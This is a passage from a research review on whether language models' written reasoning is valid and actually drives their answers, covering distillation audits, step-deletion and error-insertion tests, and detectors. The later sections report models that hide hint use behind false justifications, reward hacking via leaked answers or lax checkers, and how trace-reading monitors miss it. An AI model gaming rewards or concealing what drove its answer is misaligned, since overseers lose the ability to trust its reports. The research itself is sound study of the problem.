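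If a model's step-by-step attempts almost never reach the right answer, they earn almost no reward, so the model loses nothing by guessing directly instead. Outcome rewards then have few valid traces to reinforce, even under the theorem of Wen and colleagues. This fits the results of Yu and colleagues, in which trace scores that started low usually stayed low, and a few dozen examples from o3-mini made a large difference.

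Size alone cannot explain the pattern, since the model behind the ScaleLogic proofs had only 4 billion parameters. It came from a newer generation, though, and was trained on a mixture of problems of every depth from one step to eight. Ran-Milo and colleagues had shown that learning step-by-step reasoning from outcome rewards can depend on having easy examples like the shallow problems in this mixture. In ScaleLogic, training only on the deepest problems was much less efficient than training on the mixture.

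Tasks also differ in how much reward a model loses by skipping the reasoning. A model could solve many of the ReasoningGym puzzles by answering directly, so a useful trace earned little or no extra reward. An eight-step proof with three nearly provable decoys is much harder to guess. The hardest MATH problems, where CIR and SR both rose, are probably hard to guess too. But traces can still be invalid on tasks that need some search, as Valmeekam and colleagues found with cave-like mazes.

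Even within one data set, the effect varies by problem. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the easier levels of MATH and followed the problems it initially solved less than 10% of the time. Its success rate rose steadily on some of these but stayed below 10% on others, even though it occasionally answered them correctly and was rewarded. GPT-5-mini then scored the reasoning behind correct answers from 0 to 5. Scores rose substantially on the problems the model learned but stayed low on many of those it didn't.

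One of the unlearned problems asks for the volume of a region where x, y and z cannot be negative. The model described the region as a flat square, gave two of its corners negative coordinates, and calculated an area of 256. It then multiplied by 1/8 without justification and got 32, the correct volume. Chen and colleagues rewarded such answers more often by making sure that every batch contained a correct response to each unlearned problem, but the model still failed to learn these problems. If a shortcut had become reliable, its problem would have moved into the learned group. But reasoning in that group generally improved, so reliable shortcuts were probably not the main source of the gains.

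The remaining difference is in what each study measured.

| Study | Model | Task | Measure | Result with outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-3B | 40 puzzles; hardest MATH problems | Causal importance and sufficiency | Mixed on puzzles; both rose on MATH |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Logic problems | Truth of assertions and support for the answer | Mostly sound afterwards; not measured before |
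| Samineni and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | Errors found by GPT-4o | Fewer errors, but a weak judge |
| Palandye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45 GSM8K questions | Validity of the trace | Fell from 56% to 40% |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, 7B and 32B | Probability calculations | Method and errors, judged by o4-mini | 3B often dropped its working; larger models made fewer errors |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Easier MATH problems | Quality score from GPT-5-mini | Rose on learned problems only |
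| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo-2-1B | GSM8K | Internal signals of planted errors | No clear change |

Several of these results are compatible, because a model can make fewer mistakes in its written steps while those steps matter less to its answer, and it can write a more specific trace that contains a new mistake. To find out how often either happens, researchers would need to measure validity, sufficiency and causal importance on the same traces before and after training. Matrix manipulation would be a good place to start, because a program can calculate every intermediate grid and compare it with what the model wrote.

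## Reasoning before and after distillation in medicine

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning traces, provides the most direct demonstration that answers can improve while reasoning gets worse. Jiang and colleagues distilled a model on medical exam questions and checked each step of its reasoning before and after training. Its answers became more accurate, but the share of steps with a factual error rose from 31% to 50%.

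### The student, the teacher and the audit

The student was Qwen3-8B with its long thinking mode switched off, and the teacher was a model from the DeepSeek-V3 family. The questions came from MedQA, which has four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each of 10,178 training questions, the researchers collected two teacher traces that ended in the right answer, for a total of 20,356. If the teacher got a question wrong five times in a row, the researchers gave it the answer as a hint. Hinted traces made up 4.3% of the total.

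The audit used 1,273 test questions and one trace per question from each model. A program split each trace into at most 12 steps, following the numbering in the text or, if there was none, the paragraphs. An AI judge, Kimi-K2.6, received the question, the options, the correct answer and a single step. It was instructed to ignore tone, hedging and apparent confidence, and to decide only whether the medical content was wrong. The error rate excludes steps that the judge marked "uncertain".

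The judge evaluated each step separately, so the fluency of the rest of the trace could not affect its judgments. However, it also could not check whether a step followed from the earlier ones. The audit therefore measures whether steps are factually correct, not whether the inferences are valid or the explanation is complete.

### More correct answers and more false steps

| | Before distillation | After distillation | Teacher |
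|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by majority vote over 64 responses | 74.7% | 84.1% | – |
| Average accuracy of a single response | 71.4% | 76.2% | – |
| Calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 | – |
| Steps with a factual error | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong steps per trace | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Correct steps per trace | 5.6 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

The student's confidence also became more reliable, as its calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right) fell. When each question counts equally, the step-error rate rose by an average of 16.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 17.7). The rise is larger when all steps are pooled because questions with longer traces then count for more.

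The distilled model wrote about a third more wrong steps per trace and over 40% fewer correct ones, according to counts calculated from the published totals. Much of the rise in the error rate therefore comes from the drop in correct steps.

The gain in accuracy was about twice as large for the majority vote as for single responses. Most of the majority vote's gain came from 196 questions where the right option was already the runner-up among the untrained student's 64 answers. Distillation moved the right option into first place on 123 of them. Across the whole test, the vote went from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. A small shift in how often the student picks each of the four options can change the winner of the vote, regardless of whether the medical claims in the traces improve.

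Two clinical experts independently labelled 450 steps, 150 from each model, without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had labelled them. The researchers had chosen the steps by type and by the judge's label, so they weighted the results to match the full set of traces. The error rate after distillation was 13.0 percentage points higher according to one expert's labels and 12.9 points higher according to the other's. With so few steps per model, the true gap could be several points larger or smaller.

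The experts agreed on the label for 81.6% of the steps. Depending on the expert and the model, they classed 87% to 96% of the errors they found as medically false or clinically critical. Many of the bad steps in the distilled traces still sounded plausible. For example, a step might name the right kind of disease but overstate an association or wrongly rule out an alternative.

### Rival explanations

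Jiang and colleagues tested several ways in which the rise could be an artefact of the questions or of the measurement.

| Rival explanation | Test | Steps with an error, before → after | Average rise per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distilled traces are worse only where the answer is wrong | Use only the 784 questions where both traces end in the right answer | 22.1% → 37.5% | 12.1 points |
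| The judge marks down steps that consider other diagnoses | Hide the correct answer from the judge | 28.8% → 46.2% | 14.2 points |
| The judge reacts to the distilled model's tone | Rewrite the earlier steps as fluent prose and the later ones as a numbered outline | 26.1% → 47.7% | 18.6 points |
| The program splits the two styles of trace differently | Split every trace into groups of sentences | 60.1% → 77.5% | 13.4 points |
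| The same | Split every trace into blocks of equal word count | 59.1% → 77.3% | 15.2 points |

The comparison on 784 questions matters most to people who select training data by checking final answers. The traces from before and after distillation would both pass that check, yet the average number of wrong steps rose from 1.8 to 2.3. The average of 1.8 also shows that the model's reasoning was far from reliable before distillation.

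When the judge could see the answer key, the error rate it found in steps proposing or weighing a diagnosis nearly doubled, from 31.1% to 61.8%, the largest rise for any type of step. Without the key, the rate rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the average change per question was no longer statistically significant. The judge had probably treated some reasonable hypotheses as errors because they were not the final diagnosis. Errors still rose overall without the key, but the claim that diagnostic steps worsened most no longer held.

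The tone test is not fully independent, because Kimi-K2.6 rewrote the steps, checked that their meaning had not changed, and then judged them. The splitting tests roughly doubled the pre-distillation error rate, because longer text is more likely to contain a false claim. The 31% and 50% figures are therefore meaningful only relative to each other.

Two smaller judges, GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B, also found more errors after distillation, but the rise was only about 8 points and they left most steps undecided. If every undecided step counts as correct, the rise shrinks to 1.6 points for one and 0.25 for the other. Their results support the finding that errors increased but are weak evidence of how much. Removing the instruction to ignore style nearly doubled the rise GLM-4-32B found, to 14.3 points.

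Hinted traces are another possible cause, because a teacher that already has the answer may write a justification for it instead of working it out. To check this, Jiang and colleagues retrained the student on the 19,486 traces without hints. The original set had so few hinted traces that they are unlikely to have caused such a large rise anyway.

### Other students and other tests

The researchers repeated the procedure with larger students, other model families and other subjects. The MedQA rows below show single-response accuracy on samples of 500 questions, so the Qwen3-8B figures differ slightly from the main results.

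| Student | Test | Accuracy, before → after | Steps with an error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MedQA | 71.6% → 74.4% | 29.7% → 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | MedQA | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | MedQA | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | MedQA | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
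| Qwen3-8B | MedBullets5 (harder clinical cases) | 53.4% → 57.4% | 65.5% → 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |

Larger Qwen3 students had the same problem, but the rise was less than half as large. On MedMCQA, the student trained on MedQA made many more false statements without becoming more accurate, so traces can get worse even when accuracy doesn't improve. MedBullets5 traces went through the sentence splitter, which is one reason its error rates are so high.

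Jiang and colleagues treat mathematics as outside the scope of their medical finding because the teacher's steps on GSM8K had more errors (8.8%) than the untrained student's, and a student that copies a worse source can be expected to get worse. They saw the same mismatch on a sample of MATH problems. Even so, the GSM8K student's steps did get worse while its accuracy stayed flat. There was no clear change on ARC-Challenge, where errors fell slightly across all steps but rose by about one point when each question counted equally.

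Mistral-7B was the only student whose accuracy and reasoning steps both improved. It was the weakest at the start, with errors in more than half of its steps, so it had more to gain from the teacher. However, the improvement in its steps is uncertain because the judge left 14.9% of them undecided after distillation, compared with 0.1% before. If all the undecided steps were wrong, the error rate would have stayed at about 57%.

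### When the risk appears, and what remains unexplained

Jiang and colleagues attribute the problem to how little of an explanation a correct answer can confirm. A medical question may have four options, while its explanation makes claims about symptoms, mechanisms, tests and reasons for rejecting other diagnoses. Picking the right option confirms almost none of those claims. They expect answers to improve while reasoning gets worse when the student model also has room to improve its answers and can imitate an expert's writing style without knowing all the facts.

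A control with a weaker teacher fits this account. When Qwen3-14B supplied the traces, the distilled student's error rate was 41.1%, lower than the 50.3% with the DeepSeek teacher. The stronger teacher's explanations may have been further beyond what the student knew. But the researchers trained each student only once, and the boundary cases differ from MedQA in several ways at once. ARC-Challenge, for example, has easier questions, shorter explanations and less room for improvement, so its result cannot show which of these differences protected the reasoning.

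Jiang and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation, that the distilled model picks an answer immediately and then invents a justification. In a truncation test like that of Yu and colleagues, the probability of the model's eventual answer before the first reasoning step was 0.75 in the untrained student and 0.64 after distillation, and the distilled model settled on its answer later. It used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often as before, so readers got no extra warning of the higher error rate. Jiang and colleagues say they have not found the full cause or a remedy.

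The teacher made errors in 17% of its steps and the student in 50%, so copying the teacher's mistakes could explain only part of the rise. False statements in training traces can still do harm, at least in reinforcement learning. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) rewarded six models for correct answers to factual questions and collected false statements from the rewarded traces. They turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question and measured how often the model chose it. After training, that rate rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for false statements on questions outside the training set. The models memorised false statements just as strongly when the trace later retracted them.

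Older work shows that distillation can raise accuracy without teaching the student model to reason. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small models on commonsense questions using reasoning traces from a larger model. They placed the trace either before or after the answer, and in some versions shuffled its tokens into nonsense. The results for GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA were typical.

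| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% |
| Trace, then answer | 67.2% |
| Answer, then trace | 70.9% |
| Answer, then shuffled trace | 69.6% |
| Shuffled trace, then answer | 34.6% |

A student that answers first can't use the trace to work out its answer, so the gain must come from what the trace adds during training. Wadhwa and colleagues found that a few key words linking the question to the answer were enough to produce it. Shuffling the trace badly hurt accuracy only when the student had to write the shuffled text before answering. Jiang and colleagues' student also wrote its trace first, so the shuffling result does not directly explain its behaviour. The result still shows that a gain in accuracy after distillation is poor evidence that the student has learned the teacher's reasoning.

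### Audits of other distilled models

The closest parallel outside medicine involves questions about scientific papers. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own response and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. They split a Qwen3-4B student's responses into claims and checked whether the paper it was asked about supported each one.

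| Training | Accuracy | Claims without support in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 30.2% |
| Imitating teacher traces with correct answers | 51.4% | 35.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 43.0% |
| The same, with the key passage pointed out to the teacher | 60.6% | 24.0% |

Experts who did not know which model had written the claims found that the rate of unsupported claims rose from 28.5% to 38.3% after ordinary on-policy distillation. An unsupported claim may still be true, so this is a different failure from the false medical statements. Xu and colleagues also edited the papers so that a different answer became correct. When the student had answered correctly from the original paper, it kept the old answer 20.1% of the time before distillation and 35.8% afterwards. It had become more accurate partly by relying less on the paper it was given.

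In the last row of the table, reasoning and accuracy both improved. Only the teacher received the key passage, and only during training, yet the student's claims were better supported than before any training. Better guidance from the teacher can therefore reverse the effect, although this version requires people to mark the relevant passage for every training question.

An earlier medical study, *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), partly contradicts Jiang and colleagues. It trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on about 40,000 medical problems with written reasoning, and used GPT-4o to compare the model's reasoning steps with medical textbooks. After training, the share of steps that agreed with the textbooks rose from 49.7% to 63.4%, and accuracy rose too. But the average information in each step, measured by how much the step helped another model predict the correct answer, fell from 0.39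 to 0.22, partly because the trained model added redundant steps. Reinforcement learning without the training on written reasoning raised agreement with the textbooks to 60.2% and average information to 0.42.

How factual the student's reasoning was before distillation may explain the disagreement. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B both began with only about half of their steps correct and became more factual. Qwen3-8B began with about 70% correct and got worse. This suggests that distillation helps a student that knows little medicine and can harm one that knows more, but the two studies used different judges and training traces, so this is only a plausible reading.

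Other results are mixed or less direct:

- Ali and Hossain (2026), in *MathShikkha*, fine-tuned four small models on GPT-5.4's solutions to mathematics problems in Bangla. Human annotators found no significant change in the quality of the reasoning, only that the models kept to Bangla more consistently. Invalid reasoning lay behind 15.4% of correct answers.
- *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared Qwen and Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary versions and found more false answers on three factual benchmarks. A manual check traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps.
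- *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports higher accuracy in mathematics along with more coherent traces. Its method gives more weight to teacher reasoning that the student can reliably reproduce.

For code and most of the sciences, the evidence covers only the answers, and no comparable audit appears to exist for law. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) trained models on mathematics traces that all ended in wrong answers. On mathematics, science and coding tests, these models gained nearly as much accuracy as models trained on traces with correct answers. Auditing the reasoning is therefore more important, because accuracy barely differs between models trained on good and bad traces.

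Chemistry is a good candidate for such an audit. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a teacher's traces, which raised its accuracy at predicting reaction products from 1.2% to 31.0%. The teacher was given the correct product for all 40,000 reactions when it wrote its explanations, whereas Jiang and colleagues' teacher had a hint for only 4.3% of its traces. Aneesh and colleagues scored only the final product, so the accuracy of the student's chemical explanations is unknown.

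## Testing whether the answer depends on the written steps

A trace can look valid and still have no effect on the answer. Researchers test whether a model depends on its written steps by cutting the trace short, inserting an error, deleting a step or showing one step alone, then checking whether the answer changes. Results vary widely between models and tasks, and the answer may change or stay the same for several reasons. Some researchers therefore also look for the answer inside the network while the model is still writing.

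### Early tests on a single model

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. In another, they replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake and let the model continue from there.

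In one question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in its trace to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

Each test's score in the table is roughly the average chance that altering the trace changes the answer.

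| Questions | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model could answer almost all ARC Easy questions without a trace, so it had little need for one. The LogiQA result is more surprising, because the trace often changed the model's answers but barely improved them. Larger models depended less on their traces in most tasks, possibly because they could do more without them.

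Two further tests checked whether the trace improved accuracy for reasons other than its stated reasoning. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no trace, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the trace made little difference to accuracy, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the exact wording.

### Deleting steps from the responses of 16 models

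Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a simpler test to 16 models, including commercial ones whose internals are not public. They asked each model to reason step by step, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model answer from the question and the remaining sentences. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer.

They also showed the model the question with only one sentence of its reasoning, and measured how often it still gave its original answer. They call this share "sufficiency", but the measure doesn't show whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning alone, because the model also sees the question.

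| Model | Film reviews: necessity | Film reviews: one sentence is enough | GSM8K mathematics: necessity | GSM8K: one sentence is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| Grok-4 with reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
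| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty describe the reasoning of most general-purpose models as "decorative" and o4-mini's as genuine. On 486 medical questions, deleting a sentence from Claude's reasoning changed its answer 1.7% of the time. For o4-mini, the figure was 24% on medical questions and 74% to 88% on the other five tasks. They attribute the difference between models to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But the two DeepSeek-R1 models in their reinforcement-learning group are distilled versions, which were not themselves trained with reinforcement learning.

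The o4-mini result is doubtful. The task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, and the model had the whole review in every test. Yet with only one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original answer 1.6% of the time, and shuffling the sentences changed its answer 91% of the time. A plausible explanation is that the program could not parse many of the model's replies and counted them as changed answers. The paper describes one such problem on a news classification task, where correcting the program lowered Claude's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

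A similar doubt applies to Kimi-K2.5, which Basu and Chakraborty say needs a trace but not any particular step. On GSM8K, its accuracy was 96% with a trace and 2% without one, but deleting a sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. They rule out a formatting problem because two other ways of asking for a direct answer also failed. But without a trace, Kimi also scored only 0% to 3% on the film reviews, where guessing would give about 50%, so most of its direct answers were probably unreadable.

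Low necessity is also ambiguous. If a trace gives two good reasons for the same answer, deleting either one changes nothing, even if the model used both. Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy could explain GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% only if there were at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning, but two are enough to bring necessity down to zero. Their own experiment with artificial examples shows the effect of such overlap. In three models with supposedly decorative reasoning, deletions changed 3% to 18% of answers when a review contained a single clear cue and 28% to 35% when it contained conflicting cues.

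### Planting errors and watching for recovery

Inserting an error tests something different from deleting text, because the model has to use the false statement, ignore it or correct it. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem and had them finish it. They altered the solutions in five ways, using 100 problems for each. The models ranged from about 3 billion to several hundred billion parameters.

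| Alteration | Example | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 9 × 4 = 15 | 50–60% in small models, much less in large ones |
| Changed units | A time in minutes becomes seconds | Over 5% even in mid-sized models |
| Missing steps | The solution jumps from its first calculation to the answer | About 10% in small models |
| False claim by an expert | The problem's author "thinks" that 3/4 × 4000 = −8528 | About 10% in small models |
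| Unnecessary remarks | Rachel's favourite number is 19 | 0–6% |

The altered solution is still correct after the change of units, so a fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that the model followed a false step. Unnecessary remarks can also help, since 19 is the answer to the problem about Rachel. The solutions came from the data set, so the experiment measures how models handle someone else's reasoning, which they may treat differently from their own.

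von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the traces that nine open reasoning models had written themselves. They chose 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that every model had solved. They interrupted each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. These included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued from the altered trace eight times.

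In most cases, the majority of the eight continuations still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more often, and early changes did more damage than late ones. The models often recovered by expressing doubt with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Recovery could also make traces longer, by more than 200% for some changes.

Models recovered from most errors deliberately inserted in the trace, but rewording the trace without changing its meaning made them less accurate. The reworded traces contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models then wrote less. For these models, unlike the one Lanham and colleagues tested, wording that adds nothing to the argument can still affect the answer. The recovery rates apply only to problems that all nine models could already solve.

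### When a model copies the stated answer

If editing the steps changes the answer, the model may only have copied a result from the text. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) independently varied whether the steps and the last line of GSM8K solutions were correct. The last line usually states the answer. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B then gave the correct answer.

| | Last line right | Last line wrong |
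|---|---|---|
| Steps right | 100% | 40% |
| Steps wrong | 95% | 2% |

Spoiling the steps lowered the score by only 5 points when the last line was correct, while spoiling the last line lowered it by 60 points when the steps were correct. Results for the larger Qwen3-8B were almost the same.

This can mislead anyone who plants errors to find out which part of a trace matters. When Garcia altered the last third of each solution, the 3B model's accuracy fell by 76 points, which would suggest that the important reasoning comes at the end. After he removed the sentence stating the answer, altering the same part lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

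The largest model copied wrong answers much less often. When correct steps ended in a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave that answer every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B 1% of the time. Garcia used a more forceful false statement for the 7B model than for the two larger ones, so size may not explain the whole difference. He also found that models settled on an answer early in under 5% of cases when writing their own traces. A model can therefore work out an answer step by step and still copy a false one from a finished trace.

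### What changed and unchanged answers can mean

Suppose a researcher gives a model the trace "23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9" for the cafeteria question and alters it.

| Alteration | Answer | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The first result becomes 4 | 9 | The model ignored the trace and answered from the question |
| The first result becomes 4 | 9 | It noticed the error and recalculated |
| The first result becomes 4 | 9 | It copied the 9 at the end |
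| The first result becomes 4, and the rest is deleted | 10 | It used the 4 in its next calculation |
| The last result becomes 10 | 10 | It copied the 10 and ignored the steps |

Reading what the model writes next helps distinguish these cases, because a model that ignores an error usually does not mention it. Garcia recommends three controls: testing the model on the question alone, checking where the trace states the answer, and altering every part of the trace. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how much an altered step lowers the model's confidence, which can reveal an effect too small to change the answer. Yu and colleagues' Causal Importance score also uses probabilities.

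Even a perfect test of whether the answer depends on the written steps would not show that those steps are valid, because an answer can depend entirely on a false step. For example, the false step 23 − 20 = 4 can lead a model to answer 10.

A model may not use its trace to produce its answer, even when the trace clearly leads to that answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes information that passes from the prompt through the trace to the answer from information that goes straight from the prompt to the answer. Researchers can tell these routes apart by blocking one of them inside the network, but not by looking at the trace and the answer together.

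### Hints that models use but do not mention

Researchers can also alter the prompt instead of the trace, then check whether the trace mentions the change. In 2025, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or hidden data containing an answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The traces that omitted the hint were longer on average, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

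Anthropic also tested whether training Claude with outcome rewards on difficult mathematics and programming problems would make its traces mention the hint more often. The share of traces that did so rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% and 20% of traces, even with much more training.

A further experiment rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this on over 99% of questions, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false justification instead. In Anthropic's example, a question about what increases cancer risk comes with a hint pointing to fish, and the model writes a long argument for that answer. A reader who knew the subject could find the false steps in such a trace, but couldn't tell from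 it that the model was following a hint.

These rates depend on the models, the hints and the criteria for what counts as a mention. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints influenced 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking text but not in the answer shown to the user. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. The thinking text mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, much more often than in Anthropic's tests.

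A trace that doesn't mention the hint may still have affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. One of its tests replaces each trace that omits the hint with three dots. If the model's answer changes, the trace affected it. Different tests of faithfulness can therefore give different results for the same trace, a problem that *Lie to Me* (2026) also notes in earlier research.

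### Using early answers to detect shortcuts

If the text of a trace does not reveal a shortcut, its timing might. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, developed a method called TRACE to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is given. They assume that a shortcut takes less work than solving the problem, so a model using one should be able to earn the reward early in its trace. TRACE works as follows:

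1. It cuts the trace at several points and makes the model answer immediately.
2. It calculates the average reward for the answers at each point.
3. It plots this reward against the share of the trace the model has kept. The area under the curve is the score.
4. It flags the response if the score is higher than the model's average score before training.

Suppose the average rewards after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a trace are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The score is about 0.33. If the rewards are instead 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the score is about 0.99, which suggests that the model hardly needed the trace.

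To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained models on deliberately flawed tasks. In one mathematics task, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number, and a model learned to work through a problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of its answer. They identified shortcuts by changing the disguised answer or repairing the checker, then seeing whether the response still succeeded.

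TRACE outperformed an AI monitor that read the full reasoning trace, as measured by the F1 score, which is 1 when a detector finds every shortcut and raises no false alarms. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with disguised answers, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 and the monitor about 0.7. On programming tasks with a leaked solution, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

In mathematics, the monitor relied mostly on logical errors in the traces. Some models used an invalid step to get from their own calculation to the leaked answer, which was a sign that the calculation had not determined the answer. This didn't work for programming, where the models wrote plausible explanations of the leaked solution. TRACE can detect such cases because it doesn't depend on the trace containing an error.

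A high TRACE score suggests that a model used a shortcut but doesn't prove it. The model may have solved an easy problem in its first few lines without a shortcut and then kept writing, or guessed from a short list of options. The method can also miss shortcuts that the model already used before training, since these raise the threshold. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high scores during training would teach models to delay the shortcut until the end of the trace, but they did not test this.

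Text-based monitoring works better when the shortcut needs some calculation. When Wang and colleagues disguised 12 as 3 × 3 + 3, the model had to work out the leaked answer in its trace, where a monitor could see it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models on more complicated hints, including long multiplications and logic puzzles. The models tended to write out how they decoded a hint even when they could have decoded it silently, as long as nobody told them to hide it.

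### Decoding the answer before the trace states it

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared what nine open models wrote at each step with what their internal activations indicated. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations at a given layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They counted a model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and checked whether the trace had stated that answer yet.

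Across seven benchmarks, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement ranged from 91% for one model on symbolic logic to 4% for another on planning puzzles. In one planning puzzle, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model had committed to the answer by the first step but kept writing out its reasoning.

Li and colleagues classify 58.0% of the mismatches as "confabulated" steps, in which the model keeps writing after its internal answer has stabilised. Several checks suggest that these steps contributed little. Replacing their text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Cutting the trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. This is consistent with the model already having its answer, but a random cut may also come earlier, before the model has done the necessary work.

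Removing the part of the activations associated with the answer changed whether the model was correct in up to 55% of cases in one setting. So the decoded signal can affect the answer, although Li and colleagues report results only for the intervention strength that had the largest effect.

The 58% figure uses a broad definition that covers mismatched steps where the decoded probability barely changes. These could include steps where the probability stays low even though the answer has already appeared in the text. The logit lens may also miss answers that the network represents in a more complex way. On one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, every model's agreement was either about 90% or below 26%, with no clear relation to its size or training. This sharp split may come from the measurement rather than the models' reasoning.

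Distilling Qwen2.5 models from DeepSeek-R1 had no consistent effect on agreement, which fell by 10.6 points at 32 billion parameters, rose by 5.6 points at 14 billion and barely changed at 7 billion. MMLU-Pro accounted for most of the fall at 32 billion. Traces tended to improve accuracy most on tasks where agreement was low, though this pattern came largely from the planning puzzles. A trace can therefore help a model reach the right answer without showing when the model reached it.

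### Detecting wrong steps from the computation

The tests so far concern dependence and timing. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, instead used the network's internal computation to predict whether a written step was correct. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

1. They replace parts of the network with transcoders, which imitate those parts but use a small number of active features that are easier to interpret.
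2. For each reasoning step, they trace the strongest influences back from the output to build a graph of features, input tokens and the connections between them.
3. They summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active, how strong their influence is and how densely they are connected.
4. They train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

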